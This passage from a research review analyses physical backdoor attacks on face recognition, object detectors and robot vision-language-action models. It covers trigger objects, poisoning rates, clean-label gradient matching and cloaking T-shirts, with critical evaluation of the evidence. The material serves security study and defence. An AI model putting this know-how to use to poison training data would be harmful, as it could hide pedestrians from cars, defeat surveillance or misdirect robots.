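| Earrings | ResNet50 | 98% | 58% | 85% | 88% |
| Bandana | ResNet50 | 99% | 88% | 100% | 66% |
| Sunglasses | ResNet50 | 100% | 73% | 100% | 78% |
| Earrings | DenseNet | 100% | 86% | 93% | 63% |
| Bandana | DenseNet | 98% | 95% | 94% | 64% |
| Sunglasses | DenseNet | 95% | 100% | 98% | 82% |

With VGG16 and ResNet50, every object was a less effective trigger when it was off the face, and the earrings were as effective as the other objects when they were on it. A physical trigger therefore has to be in the part of the picture that the model relies on.

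With DenseNet, however, sunglasses at the neck had a higher success rate than sunglasses over the eyes, and the bandana's success rate fell by only 3 points. Clean accuracy dropped instead, to between 63% and 82%.

The supplement's explanation is that training has to reduce the loss on the mislabelled photographs, and a model that makes little use of the trigger can do this by linking the target's name to the faces in them. It then misidentifies people who aren't wearing anything unusual, usually as the target. Some of the off-face "successes" on DenseNet might therefore have happened without the trigger. Settling this would require success rates for the same people without the objects.

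The layers that the researchers left fixed may also have contributed. They had already been trained to tell thousands of people apart, a task that favors ignoring earrings because people change them. Gu and colleagues' digit networks had no such earlier training, and they learned to respond to a single pixel in the corner. A face network might also learn to use earrings if all its layers were retrained, but Wenger and colleagues did not report that test.

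### An attacker with less control

In the main experiment, the attacker could poison photographs of everyone the model knew. The group also tested a weaker attacker, such as a dishonest crowdworker who contributes only part of a dataset. They added 65 public figures to the ten volunteers and chose the targets from the public figures. The attacker controlled only the volunteers' photographs and poisoned a quarter of them.

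Sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time, the filled-in tattoo 99%, the bandana 98% and the outline tattoo 97%. The stickers fell to 85% and the white tape to 68%. Clean accuracy was at least 96% for every trigger. The researchers also retrained the last five layers in further tests with up to 500 people, and sunglasses and the bandana still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

In one respect, these results are more worrying than the ten-person ones, because the volunteers could pass as the target even though the attacker had no control over the target's own photographs.

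Another attacker might have no photographs of people wearing the object. To simulate this, Wenger and colleagues pasted pictures of the sunglasses and bandana onto ordinary photographs of the volunteers for training, then tested the models on people wearing the real objects. The real objects worked about as well as the pasted ones across poisoning rates from 0 to 40%. They concluded that pasted accessories can adequately replace real ones in training.

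### Pasted sunglasses and pasted squares

That conclusion seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that the corner square they pasted into training images stopped working in photographs. The two experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the difference in results.

The sunglasses used by Wenger and colleagues differed from Li and colleagues' square in three ways. The square was three pixels wide, while sunglasses cover much of the upper face. Placement also differed, since Wenger and colleagues fitted the accessories to faces that were not all in the same position. The third difference was data augmentation, the practice of varying the training images at random. Wenger and colleagues mirrored all their training images, including the poisoned ones, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width. The pasted sunglasses therefore received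 much of the variation that the square lacked.

The idea that these differences explain the results is an inference, because nobody changed them one at a time. Size alone is unlikely to be enough, since Xue and colleagues' ordinary trojan mostly failed in a complex scene even with glasses as the trigger, and Chen and colleagues needed real photographs as well as edited ones.

A newer experiment suggests a fourth factor, how much of the network the owner retrains. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) trained a model on 100 people, using 30 poisoned photographs for sunglasses and 26 for a fake beard. They compared pasted accessories with real ones and tested both versions on photographs of somebody wearing the real object.

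| Accessory in the poisoned photographs | Only the last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted sunglasses | 73% | 17% |
| Real sunglasses | 99% | 99.5% |
| Pasted fake beard | 86% | 60% |
| Real fake beard | 99.7% | 100% |

The real accessories worked whether some layers were fixed or every layer could change, but the pasted sunglasses lost most of their effect when every layer could change. One plausible reason is that the fixed layers respond to pasted and real sunglasses in much the same way, because they learned from ordinary photographs of faces. A network that can change all its layers can learn details found only in the pasted version, such as sharp edges or uniform lighting.

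Each figure averages three training runs with a single pair of people, and the 73% result varied widely between runs (standard deviation 18.5 points). The drop to 17% is still too large to dismiss. Wenger and colleagues' finding about pasted accessories therefore holds for their set-up, in which training changed only the last two layers, but an attacker couldn't rely on it in other set-ups.

### Setting off the trojan by accident

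Chen and colleagues checked whether other glasses activated their trojan. Wenger and colleagues later ran a broader test by photographing the volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery.

The bandana was a poor trigger by this measure, because more than half of the 26 accessories activated its trojan over 50% of the time. Headbands and hats were especially likely to do so. The same accessories activated the sunglasses trojan about 20% of the time on average. Of 15 other pairs of sunglasses tested, only one ever activated it.

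The difference came from the clean data, in which three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses, so the model had to learn that glasses in general did not indicate the target. When the researchers removed those three people and trained new models, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the trojan every time, and the average activation rate for the other 26 accessories rose above 50%.

This supports the explanation suggested earlier for why Chen and colleagues' trojan ignored the wrong glasses. It also means the attacker doesn't fully control how specific a trigger is. Adding correctly labelled pictures of people in other bandanas reduced the accidental activations of the bandana trigger but did not eliminate them.

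### Is it a serious threat?

Wenger and colleagues conclude that physical trojans "pose a serious real-world threat to critical classification tasks." Their experiments show that common objects can be very effective triggers, but they are much weaker evidence about how likely an attack is to succeed against a working system.

The most obvious problem is the poisoning rate, since the group says the attacker has to poison 15% to 25% of the training data. Training used 80% of the clean photographs, or about 43 of each person. A 25% poisoning rate adds about 143 pictures of people wearing the trigger, all under the target's name. Anyone who opened the target's folder would see that most of the photographs showed other people wearing the same sunglasses.

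The dataset is also small. The ten volunteers who posed for the poisoned photographs also tested the trojan, so the main results don't show whether the sunglasses would make the model misclassify a stranger as the target. Chen and colleagues' smaller test used people who weren't in the training data, with mixed results. Because the experiment trained only the last two layers, its results may not hold for owners who retrain the whole network.

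Evidence for objects other than faces is even weaker. In a test with nine kinds of everyday object, a smiley-face sticker worked as a trigger about 90% of the time. But the clean pictures came from ImageNet, a public collection, while the researchers photographed the stickered objects in their own surroundings. The model might have learned to recognise the surroundings or the camera instead of the sticker. The supplement describes no photographs of the same objects without the sticker.

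Dao and colleagues' results answer two of the objections to the face experiment. Thirty mislabelled photographs of a person in real sunglasses, a poisoning rate of 0.29%, were enough for a success rate of about 99%, even when the whole network was retrained. This is the closest thing to a replication of Wenger and colleagues' study, with different volunteers and a larger set of names, but it is only a partial one. It used one wearer and one target for each accessory, and the wearer had posed for the poisoned photographs. The test also included all the photographs of the wearer with the accessory, some of which may have been in the training data. The study didn't repeat the comparison of trigger positions.

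Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, also worked with a face network that responded to accessories such as green sunglasses or a red hat. They aimed to find the triggers, which is a separate problem. Wenger and colleagues tested four defences, with discouraging results.

The remaining objection, made in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024), is that attacks that require changing the training data are "far from feasible", because attackers often know nothing about the system they want to fool. This slightly overstates the case. Wenger and colleagues' attacker doesn't need to know the network's design or weights, and neither does a crowdworker who contributes photographs. But an outsider can't poison a model that has already been trained, and an attacker who doesn't know where the training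 data comes from won't know where to send the photographs. The threat is probably serious for an organisation that trains on images from people it can't vouch for, and much less so for one that controls its own data.

### Poisoned photographs with correct labels

Mislabelled photographs are easy to spot, so researchers have looked for ways to plant a trojan without them. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned photograph shows the person named on its label. Dao, Le and colleagues tested such attacks with physical triggers in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024), an earlier version of the 2026 paper. They collected 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers and seven accessories. Of these, 3,344 showed no trigger, 9,790 showed one of the accessories, and 8,104 served to test for accidental activations.

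The attacker takes some of the target's own photographs, in which no trigger appears, and changes their pixels slightly. The trojan is meant for one particular wearer. If $\tilde{x}$ is a photograph of that person with the trigger, the attacker looks for the changes $\delta$ that solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\ \mathrm{loss}\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(\tilde{x}),\,y^*\big)$$

$\theta(\delta)$ denotes the weights that normal training produces when the training set includes the altered photographs. Unlike the $\delta$ in an adversarial example, which alters the picture being classified, this $\delta$ alters other pictures before training and matters only because it changes the weights.

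Solving this exactly would require retraining the model after every small adjustment to $\delta$, so the group tried several approximations. Gradient matching was the most successful overall. It looks for changes to the photographs that make training on them push the weights in nearly the same direction as training on mislabelled photographs of the wearer would. The model then learns nearly what it would have learned from mislabelled photographs, although nobody has added any to the dataset.

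In the 2024 experiments, the attacker altered 5% of the target's photographs. When each pixel value could change by up to 16 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, real sunglasses triggered the misclassification 85% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of people. When the limit was 8 steps, the success rate was still 97% for one pair, but between 0% and 23% for the other four. Fainter changes are harder to notice, but they make the attack less reliable.

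One of the pairs also shows why a clean-model control matters. A model trained without poisoned photographs still identified the wearer as the target in 26% of the pictures with sunglasses. The researchers think this happened because the target's eyeglasses looked like the sunglasses. This was the pair that did so well with faint changes, so part of its success came from an association the model had learned without poisoning, as with Sharif and colleagues' wearer C.

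The 2026 version of the attack did better against the 100-person model. It used gradient matching to alter 30 of the target's photographs and succeeded 95% of the time when only the last layer was retrained, and 99% when the whole network was. The test used all of the wearer's photographs with the trigger, including the half that had been used to compute the changes. Even if the attack succeeded on that entire half, it must have succeeded on at least 90% of the other half.

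Animals were harder than faces because a ball or a phone can appear at any size and anywhere in the picture. The researchers photographed cats with such objects and tried to make a model classify the cats as a different species. In the table, "mislabelled photographs" are real photographs with the object in the scene.

| Trigger and training | Pasted object | Mislabelled photographs | Clean-label attack |
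|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball, last layer only | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Tennis ball, whole network | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| Phone, last layer only | 35% | 78% | 87% |
| Phone, whole network | 1% | 56% | 62% |

Dao and colleagues emphasise that the clean-label attack beat mislabelled photographs in all four cases. When the whole network was retrained, however, the margins were 2 and 5 points, and the results varied by about as much across the three runs. It is safer to conclude that the clean-label attack did about as well without any wrong labels, and that neither attack was dependable against a fully retrained network.

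Unlike the simpler attack, this one also requires some knowledge of the network's design. In a test with the tennis ball, changes computed for one design succeeded at most 2.4% of the time on three others. Computing them for all four designs at once raised success to between 87% and 94% on three of them and 37% on the fourth, but this was tested only on those same four designs. The attacker also has to alter the target's photographs before training and have pictures of the wearer with the trigger. The 2024 paper also lists accidental activation by other objects and other people as a limitation.

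In *Narcissus* (2023), Zeng, Pan and colleagues tried a clean-label trojan outside image files before Dao and colleagues did. They reported that their attack worked with a physical trigger after they had poisoned less than 0.05% of the training set. Dao and colleagues object that *Narcissus* gives too little detail about its physical experiment to judge the result. The *Narcissus* trigger was also a conspicuous computed pattern, whereas sunglasses attract no attention.

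### Triggers that nobody photographed

Staging photographs is slow, which limits both researchers and attackers. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) instead searched public image collections for objects that already appear alongside several of the things a model has to recognise, then relabelled those pictures to create poisoned data. In *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets*, Yang, La and colleagues (2024) built an automated system that generates the object, and reported high success rates on real photographs.

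*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents VSSC, a method that uses a language model to suggest objects that would look natural in a set of pictures, an image-editing model to add one, and a third model to check the result. Each picture gets its own version of the object, with a different shape, position and lighting, so the trigger varies far more than a pasted copy does.

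The researchers trained models to recognise dog breeds or types of food, then took 100 photographs with each real trigger object. The attack succeeded on 59% to 68% of these photographs at a poisoning rate of 5%, and on 81% to 100% at a rate of 30%. On edited test images, the same triggers had succeeded 90% to 97% of the time at the 5% rate, so generated variety narrows the gap between edited images and photographs but does not close it.

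Some objects could not be added convincingly. Fewer than 1% of the attempts to add a food bag to pictures of dogs passed the automatic check, and the attack performed much worse. It is also hard to choose a trigger for a dataset that mixes animals and vehicles, because a collar looks natural on a dog but not on a lorry.

In one study, 40 participants tried to tell pictures with a real dog harness from pictures with a generated one, and they were wrong 51% of the time. They judged the harness, not the label, and the poisoned pictures were still labeled with the wrong breed. A careful checker could notice that however realistic the harness looked. With a generated trigger, the attacker doesn't have to stage photographs but still needs false labels unless the attack is clean-label.

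Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested face verification, in which a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. They poisoned 1% of about 500,000 photographs. People wearing real green glasses then passed as the target in 81% of comparisons, and people wearing real bandanas in 92%. With green glasses pasted on in the usual way, the rate was 63%.

These percentages may make the attack look stronger than it was. The paper doesn't report a success rate for an untampered model, and two of the older digital attacks in the same comparison scored 48% to 49% on both edited files and printed copies. If those attacks failed, the task may produce a "success" about half the time without a working trojan, and the 63% for pasted glasses would be only slightly better.

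## Triggers for object detectors in real scenes

*Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) describes a trojan that a team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory planted in a common object detector during training. The detector labelled a person "teddy bear" when a bull's-eye pattern appeared with them. It still labelled people correctly without the pattern, and the pattern had no effect when it appeared with other kinds of object.

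This trojan therefore makes the detector give the false label only when the object is a person and the bull's-eye is present. The detector can learn this rule because training scores each object in a picture separately, so the pattern can change the person's label without changing the label of a chair in the same picture. Requiring a person also makes accidental triggering less likely, since a bull's-eye on an archery target with nobody near it would have no effect.

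The article doesn't give a success rate, name the detector, or report how many people and scenes the team tried. Like Gu and colleagues' photograph of a Post-it note, the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

### Relabelling, hiding and creating objects

A classifier gives a whole picture one label. A detector has to find the objects as well, so its output is a list:

$$f_\theta(x)=\{(\hat b_j,\hat y_j,s_j)\}_{j=1}^{M}$$

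Each entry in the detector's output has a box $\hat b_j$, a label $\hat y_j$ and a confidence score $s_j$. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) write the training loss as a weighted sum of three terms, for wrong labels, badly placed boxes and mistakes about whether a box contains an object. A false label in the training data mainly affects the label term, while a missing annotation affects the object term and teaches the detector to treat the object as background.

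An attacker can try to relabel an object, hide it or create one that isn't there. Hiding is usually harder than relabelling, because a detector produces many overlapping boxes for each object and the attack has to suppress all of them.

| Goal | Example | Is it a targeted misclassification? |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel | A person with a bull's-eye becomes a "teddy bear" | Yes, if the attacker chose the label |
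| Hide | A person in a certain T-shirt gets no box | No, because the detector outputs no label for the person |
| Create | A detector reports people where there is only a mug | Yes, if the attacker chose the label |

The word "targeted" can mean something else in this literature. In *DETOUR*, a 2026 paper discussed below, a "targeted disappearance" makes only objects of a chosen class vanish. In the same paper's "untargeted misclassification", the attacker trains the detector to replace every label with the next one on a list. The attacker has chosen these labels, but any wrong label counts as a success.

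*FIGhost* (2025) achieved all three goals on physical road signs, using fluorescent ink that glows under an ultraviolet lamp. Its real-world test used 104 images taken from 5 metres away. The attack worked on detectors and on vision-language models, which describe pictures in words.

### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

A cloaking trojan hides people from an object detector. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) ran a large physical test of one in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*. Their main trigger was a plain blue T-shirt, bought online for about $3.50. They made poisoned training data from 552 images and tested the trojan on 19 videos with about 11,800 frames, including a video filmed in a crowded underground cafeteria.

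The researchers tested three one-stage detectors (YOLO-V3, YOLO-V4 and CenterNet) and one two-stage detector, Faster R-CNN. When the attacker supplied the training data or ran the training, the attack's average success rate was above 98% on each one-stage detector in nearly all of the six general scenarios. The rate reached up to 94% on Faster R-CNN, but only when the attacker controlled the training. When a user adapted a trojaned CenterNet to new categories, the average was 78%. Distance and lighting affected the results most, because they determine how well the camera captures the shirt.

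Clean accuracy was indistinguishable from that of an untampered detector. The poisoned data would also be hard to spot, because a checker would have to notice that one person in a busy scene had no box. Human annotators miss objects anyway, so a few missing boxes look like carelessness. The poisoned data in Wenger and colleagues' face experiment would have been easier to spot, since anyone who opened the target's folder would have seen the wrong people in it.

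Poisoned data alone did not work well on Faster R-CNN, even at a poisoning rate of 3%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to how two-stage detectors learn. A one-stage detector predicts boxes and labels together, while a two-stage detector first proposes boxes that may contain something and then classifies and adjusts them. The detector misses a person if either stage fails, so the extra stage doesn't in itself protect against the attack.

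A likelier reason is the way Faster R-CNN picks its training examples. A detector learns to ignore an unannotated person only when training uses that part of the picture as an example of background. YOLO learns from nearly every position in every picture, but Faster R-CNN draws only a small sample of boxes from each, so it will often skip the unannotated person while still learning from all the annotated people. The group's remedy fits this explanation, since the attack worked when they changed the loss function and kept the same poisoned data.

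The resistance may also depend on the poisoning rate. Earlier studies of hiding attacks on two-stage detectors, with digital triggers, used rates of 5% to 20%.

### The same idea with a printed face

Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, got much lower success rates with another T-shirt, printed with a picture of a face. They had trained a YOLOv5 detector on images edited to include the face, scaled to the size of each person. During training, they also searched for the distortions most likely to stop the trojan from working and taught the detector to respond to the trigger despite them.

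They then filmed nine videos with a phone, three in each setting. The table shows the share of cases in which the detector missed the person wearing the shirt, averaged over the three videos in each setting.

| Setting | Untampered detector | Ordinary trojan | Trojan with the added training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 3.0% | 15.5% | 59.2% |
| Outdoors, sunny | 2.3% | 4.5% | 53.3% |
| Outdoors, rain | 1.5% | 5.2% | 68.8% |

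The first column is a control, in which a clean detector missed the person in at most 5% of cases in any video, so the shirt alone rarely hid its wearer. Outdoors, the detector with the ordinary trojan missed the person only slightly more often than the clean one.

Results varied within a setting, from 36% to 63% in the sun, for example. Qian and colleagues changed one condition at a time in a computer-generated scene, where the improved trojan's success rate fell from 100% at 2 metres to 79% at 12 metres. Turning the person 60 degrees away from the camera reduced the rate to 29%.

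Nobody has tested the two shirts under the same conditions, so it is unclear why the blue one did so much better. A large block of plain colour is probably easier to recognise at a distance than a printed face. The training images may also matter, since Ma and colleagues used photographs of the real shirt rather than pasted pictures. Zhao and colleagues add that two earlier cloaking studies led by Ma included extra training photographs from situations in which the trojan had done badly. This makes a trojan more robust, but also more likely to pass a test in similar situations.

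### A person under an umbrella

The trigger in *CIS-BA*, from December 2025, is an arrangement of two objects. When a person holds an umbrella overhead, the detector labels the person "stop sign" or, in another version, doesn't detect them. Any person and any umbrella should do. According to Ma and colleagues, an attack from 2020 had already made a detector label a person with an umbrella as a traffic light. The newer attack defines the arrangement by geometry. If $p$ is the person's box and $u$ the umbrella's, with vertical positions measured downwards from the top of the picture, the trigger is present when

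$$y_u^{\min}<y_p^{\min}<y_u^{\max}\quad\text{and}\quad x_u^{\min}<x_p^{\min}<x_p^{\max}<x_u^{\max}$$

The top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the umbrella's box extends past the person's on both sides. Zhao and colleagues argue that such relations change less with light and viewing angle than colours and patterns do.

The attacker only needs to alter annotations, because the training data already contains suitable pictures. Of the 118,287 training photographs in COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, 1,779 contained the arrangement, which gives a poisoning rate of 1.5%.

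The group filmed nine videos with a phone, totaling about 17,000 frames, or less than five minutes at 60 frames a second. In six of them, the arrangement stayed the same while the conditions changed.

| Conditions | Relabelled, YOLO-V3 | Relabelled, YOLO-V8 | Hidden, YOLO-V3 | Hidden, YOLO-V8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, 1–11 m, up to 90° to either side | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Backlit corridor, 4–12 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
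| Strong sun, 3–9 m, various angles | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Shade and strong sun, 4–8 m | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Indoors, 5.5 m, full turn | 99.9% | 95.7% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Indoors, 1–17 m | 98.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% | 96.4% |

These rates are very high and barely depend on the light. But the group did not film a shirt or any other visual trigger in the same scenes, so we can't conclude from the videos that geometry is the reason. They also didn't run an untampered detector on the videos. This hardly matters for relabelling, because an untampered detector would seldom mistake a person for a stop sign. It matters more for hiding, because an untampered detector might also miss a person who is far away or whose umbrella covers part of their head.

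The detector's prediction grids give better evidence that it learned the relation itself. YOLO-V3 makes predictions on several grids, and the false stop sign appeared on a coarse one, whose cells each cover a wide area. The finest grid showed no trace of the trojan, probably because each of its cells covers too little of the picture to include both the person and the umbrella. In a scene with three people, the coarse grid gave a high stop-sign score only to the one who met the condition.

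In the other three videos, the person moved the umbrella in and out of position. The false-trigger rate is how often the detector still made the attacker's intended error in frames without the full arrangement.

| People and umbrellas | Relabelled, YOLO-V3 | Relabelled, YOLO-V8 | False triggers, YOLO-V3 | False triggers, YOLO-V8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, first umbrella | 98.8% | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
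| Second person, first umbrella | 99.4% | 98.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| First person, second umbrella | 95.7% | 92.5% | 1.5% | 11.0% |

For the hiding version, false triggers averaged 0.5% on YOLO-V3 and 1.6% on YOLO-V8. In the video with the second umbrella, the false triggers and the failed attacks both came from frames that only just missed or only just met the trigger's definition, where one box edge was almost level with another. The detector seems to have learned an approximate version of the rule. Two people and two umbrellas are also a small sample for a trigger that is supposed to work with any person and any umbrella.

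### A mug from many sides

*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in triggers that stay in one place during training. In tests on DETR, a detector that relates every part of the picture to every other part, a trojan trained with a patch in the top left corner worked well there and mostly failed elsewhere. Success also depended on the patch's size. A trojan trained with a patch 50 pixels wide succeeded 87% of the time at that width and about 70% at 100 pixels, but less than 10% at 10 pixels, which is how small a distant object would look.

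Their trigger was a real mug, which they photographed from many directions. During training, they inserted these views at various sizes and positions. They measured success with the trigger in the top left corner and averaged over positions 50 pixels apart across the whole image.

| Goal | Fixed patch, corner | Fixed patch, all positions | Mug, corner | Mug, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel objects as "person" | 85.2% | 4.5% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
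| Hide one class of object | 99.6% | 9.7% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Hide every object | 96.7% | 16.2% | 97.7% | 90.6% |
| Create objects with a chosen label | 100% | 27.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Create objects with random labels | 100% | 58.3% | 99.7% | 96.9% |

The varied training solved the problem of position, at least on edited images. But Liu and colleagues pasted the mug into COCO photographs for testing as well as training, and never filmed it in a test scene. The experiment therefore doesn't meet the standard for physical tests set out earlier, and the paper has no videos, physical success rate or results for different lighting. Its statement that cameras in working systems can reliably activate the trojan is a prediction.

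The edited tests were also fairly narrow. The main results cover mugs 50 and 70 pixels wide, and a mug that appears 70 pixels wide would appear 50 pixels wide at 1.4 times the distance. Relabelling across all positions fell from 82.6% at 50 pixels to 78.5% at 70 pixels.

The counting rule also makes the attack look more successful. Under the paper's detailed definition, relabelling succeeds if at least one object in the picture gets the chosen label, and creation succeeds if at least one false box appears. Untampered detectors sometimes draw false boxes too, but the paper gives no success rates for an untampered detector. Such errors might explain why the fixed patch still "created" random objects 58% of the time after it had moved away from its corner.

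The attacker also needs far more control than in *CIS-BA*. Liu and colleagues assume a malicious supplier who runs the whole training process. They put the mug in 30% of the training images for the relabelling attack and 70% for the hiding attack.

### Would ordinary life set these trojans off?

The umbrella trojan would certainly activate by accident. Its reported false-trigger rate is low because it counts only frames in which the umbrella was out of position. If a stranger walked past with an umbrella overhead and activated the trojan, that would count as correct behaviour.

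About 1.5% of COCO's training photographs contain the arrangement, which gives a rough idea of how often this would happen. Among 100 similar photographs, the chance that at least one contains it is about 78%. A street camera would record almost no cases on a dry day and many in the rain.

The attacker can't easily fix this by choosing a rarer arrangement. Since the attack only alters annotations, the arrangement must already be in the training images, and Zhao and colleagues found that success levelled off only once more than 0.9% of those images contained it. If the detector is used in scenes like those it was trained on, about one picture in every hundred will contain the trigger. NIST's definition of a trojan attack hardly fits this case, because under that definition the trigger should rarely occur where the model normally operates.

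The owner's test images would also contain the trigger. If the arrangement is as common in COCO's 5,000 validation photographs as in the training set, about 75 of them have it. Average precision still fell by no more than 0.9 points, because the score averages over 80 categories and few of the people in COCO are under umbrellas. An owner who looked through the individual errors would find people labelled "stop sign", all of them under umbrellas.

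Whether the other trigger objects would cause accidental activations depends on how specific a rule the detector learned. Wenger and colleagues' bandana trojan responded to many other accessories, while their sunglasses trojan did not respond to nearly all other sunglasses because the clean data contained people in glasses. COCO contains many correctly labelled cups, so Liu and colleagues' detector may have learned to tell their mug from others, but they did not test other mugs or report a false-activation rate. Ma and colleagues similarly criticise Qian and colleagues for not testing the same T-shirt design in a different colour. Even a detector that responds only to one exact product can be triggered by accident if the product is a cheap shirt that anyone can order.

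The bull's-eye is less of a risk because it only works alongside a person, although some people wear bull's-eyes on their clothes. The markings in *FIGhost* should almost never activate by accident, since they need an ultraviolet lamp.

Accidental activations are less likely to expose a cloaking trojan than a relabelling one. If a trojan labels a person "stop sign" or "teddy bear", the absurd error appears in the detector's output, and someone may investigate. If it hides the person, the output shows no trace of the error, and the owner would have to compare the output with the original video to notice. Accidental activations of a cloaking trojan are also more dangerous to the people who cause them than those of a relabelling trojan.

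Some attackers might want a common trigger. Ma and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a company's uniform the trigger, so that self-driving cars fail to detect its employees. The employees would activate the trojan every day without knowing it existed, and the attacker wouldn't need to be nearby. A burglar who wants to evade a camera, however, needs a trigger that nobody else uses, or the owner may find the trojan before the burglary.

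None of these experiments involved a moving car, and as with the stop-sign stickers, a high success rate per frame doesn't establish how a car would behave. If a trojan hides a pedestrian in 98% of frames, a detector processing 60 frames a second would still detect the person about once a second on average, and the car may have other sensors, such as LiDAR. The relabelling trojan could cause a different problem in cars with the spatial memorization that Wang and colleagues found. A single false detection may be enough for such a car to store a stop sign, and the car might then keep responding to it after the person with the umbrella had walked away.

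## Triggers seen by robots

An object detector outputs boxes and labels, and another system has to act on them. In many newer robots, a single vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the plate", and outputs the robot's next movements. If such a model contains a trojan, a trigger can directly cause a wrong action.

### From a wrong label to a wrong movement

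Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, write the model as a function of an image $v$ and an instruction $l$. For a robot arm, its output is seven numbers, which fall into three groups:

$$f_\theta(v,l)=(p,\,r,\,g)$$

Here $p$ is three numbers that set how far the gripper moves in each direction, $r$ is three numbers that set how far it turns, and $g$ is one number that sets whether it opens or closes. After the arm moves, the camera takes another picture and the model computes the next action.

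OpenVLA, one of the first such models with public weights, divides the range of each number in an action into 256 steps and picks one step for each. Every action is therefore a set of small classifications, and a trojan that makes the model pick particular wrong steps causes targeted misclassification in the literal sense. Other models, such as $\pi_0$, start from random numbers and gradually turn them into a smooth movement. They have no list of labels, so the counterpart of a wrong label is a movement that serves the attacker's goal.

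These models learn by imitating demonstrations, which are recordings of the arm doing a task correctly. The trojan objective is the same two-part sum as for a classifier, with movements in place of labels. In a poisoned demonstration, the trigger is present and the arm does what the attacker wants.

*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting trojans while a robot is running, illustrates three goals an attacker might have with one simulated task, putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. One trojan drives the arm away from the objects, another makes it pick up a different box, and a third opens the gripper partway through the task. The first trojan comes from *BadVLA* (2025), which used a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick as triggers in simulation.

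### Errors over many steps

A classifier gives one answer, but a robot needs a long series of actions to finish a task. Suppose a trojan shifts every movement by 1 millimetre. After 100 movements, the gripper is 10 centimetres off course if nothing corrects it. But the model sees a new picture each time. If it makes up a tenth of the existing gap with every movement, the error in millimetres follows

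$$e_{t+1}=0.9\,e_t+1$$

and never exceeds 10 millimetres. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, argue that this kind of feedback can dilute a trigger's effect, and that it is one reason why trojan methods for image captioning work badly on robots.

Feedback can also help the attacker. The trigger often stays in view, so it can influence every step. Once the arm is holding the wrong object, the next camera image probably resembles the middle of a poisoned demonstration, which makes the model more likely to continue the poisoned behavior.

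Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, measured the stage at which such attacks fail. Their trojan makes a robot ignore its instruction, pick up the trigger object and put it on a plate. They compared three methods over 500 simulated runs each, dividing every run into five stages: approach, grasp, lift, release and stable placement. With all three methods, the arm nearly always approached the trigger. One older method's success rate then fell 50 percentage points between lifting and releasing the object, and another's fell 45 points between releasing it and placing it stably. The group's own method completed the task in 86.4% of runs.

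It was therefore easy to make the robot start the wrong task, but harder to make it finish. If each of the five stages independently worked 90% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only 59% of the time. The 86.4% rate also depended on a trigger whose surface, size and position the researchers had computed to suit the model. With the original object, the rate was 20.4%.

### Three attacks on one arm

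Li and colleagues' AttackVLA study tested an adversarial attack and two trojan attacks on the same robot, a seven-jointed Franka arm controlled by a model called $\pi_0$-fast. For the adversarial attack, TMA, the researchers printed a pattern they had computed for simulation and placed it in the real scene. TabVLA, an earlier trojan, makes the arm open its gripper when a blue cube is present. The group's own trojan, BackdoorVLA, is triggered only when a blue cube is present and the instruction contains the word "magic". It makes the arm put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin or, in a second trojaned model, on a plate. The poisoning rate was 4%.

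The simulated results in the table are averages over the four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated tabletop tasks.

| Attack | Trigger or pattern on the real arm | What counted as success | $\pi_0$-fast in simulation | Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMA (adversarial) | Printed pattern | Any failed task | 24.8% | 42.5% |
| TabVLA (trojan) | Blue cube | Arm stays static | 94.0% | 20.0% |
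| BackdoorVLA (trojan) | Blue cube and a word | Arm carries out the attacker's sequence | 48.2% | 50.0% |

The figures in the last column measure different kinds of success, so they can't be read as a ranking. Dropping the chicken on the table counts as a success for the printed pattern but not for BackdoorVLA, which has to make the arm complete a particular task. The figure for TabVLA is harder to interpret. By the paper's definition, it counts trials in which the arm stays still, but the published pictures show the gripper opening midway and dropping the chicken.

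The 42.5% may also have little to do with the pattern. Without a trigger, the BackdoorVLA models completed 60% of their tasks, so they failed 40% of the time with nobody attacking them. If an untampered $\pi_0$-fast does about as well, the printed pattern added almost nothing. The group ran 200 trials, and even with 200 in each condition, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 2.5 points. The simulated results point the same way, because trojaned versions of $\pi_0$-fast failed 22% to 25% of tasks without a trigger. Li and colleagues warn that ordinary failures can inflate this kind of rate, but their main results don't include an untampered arm working without the pattern. (The pattern clearly does work on OpenVLA, where it made every simulated task fail.)

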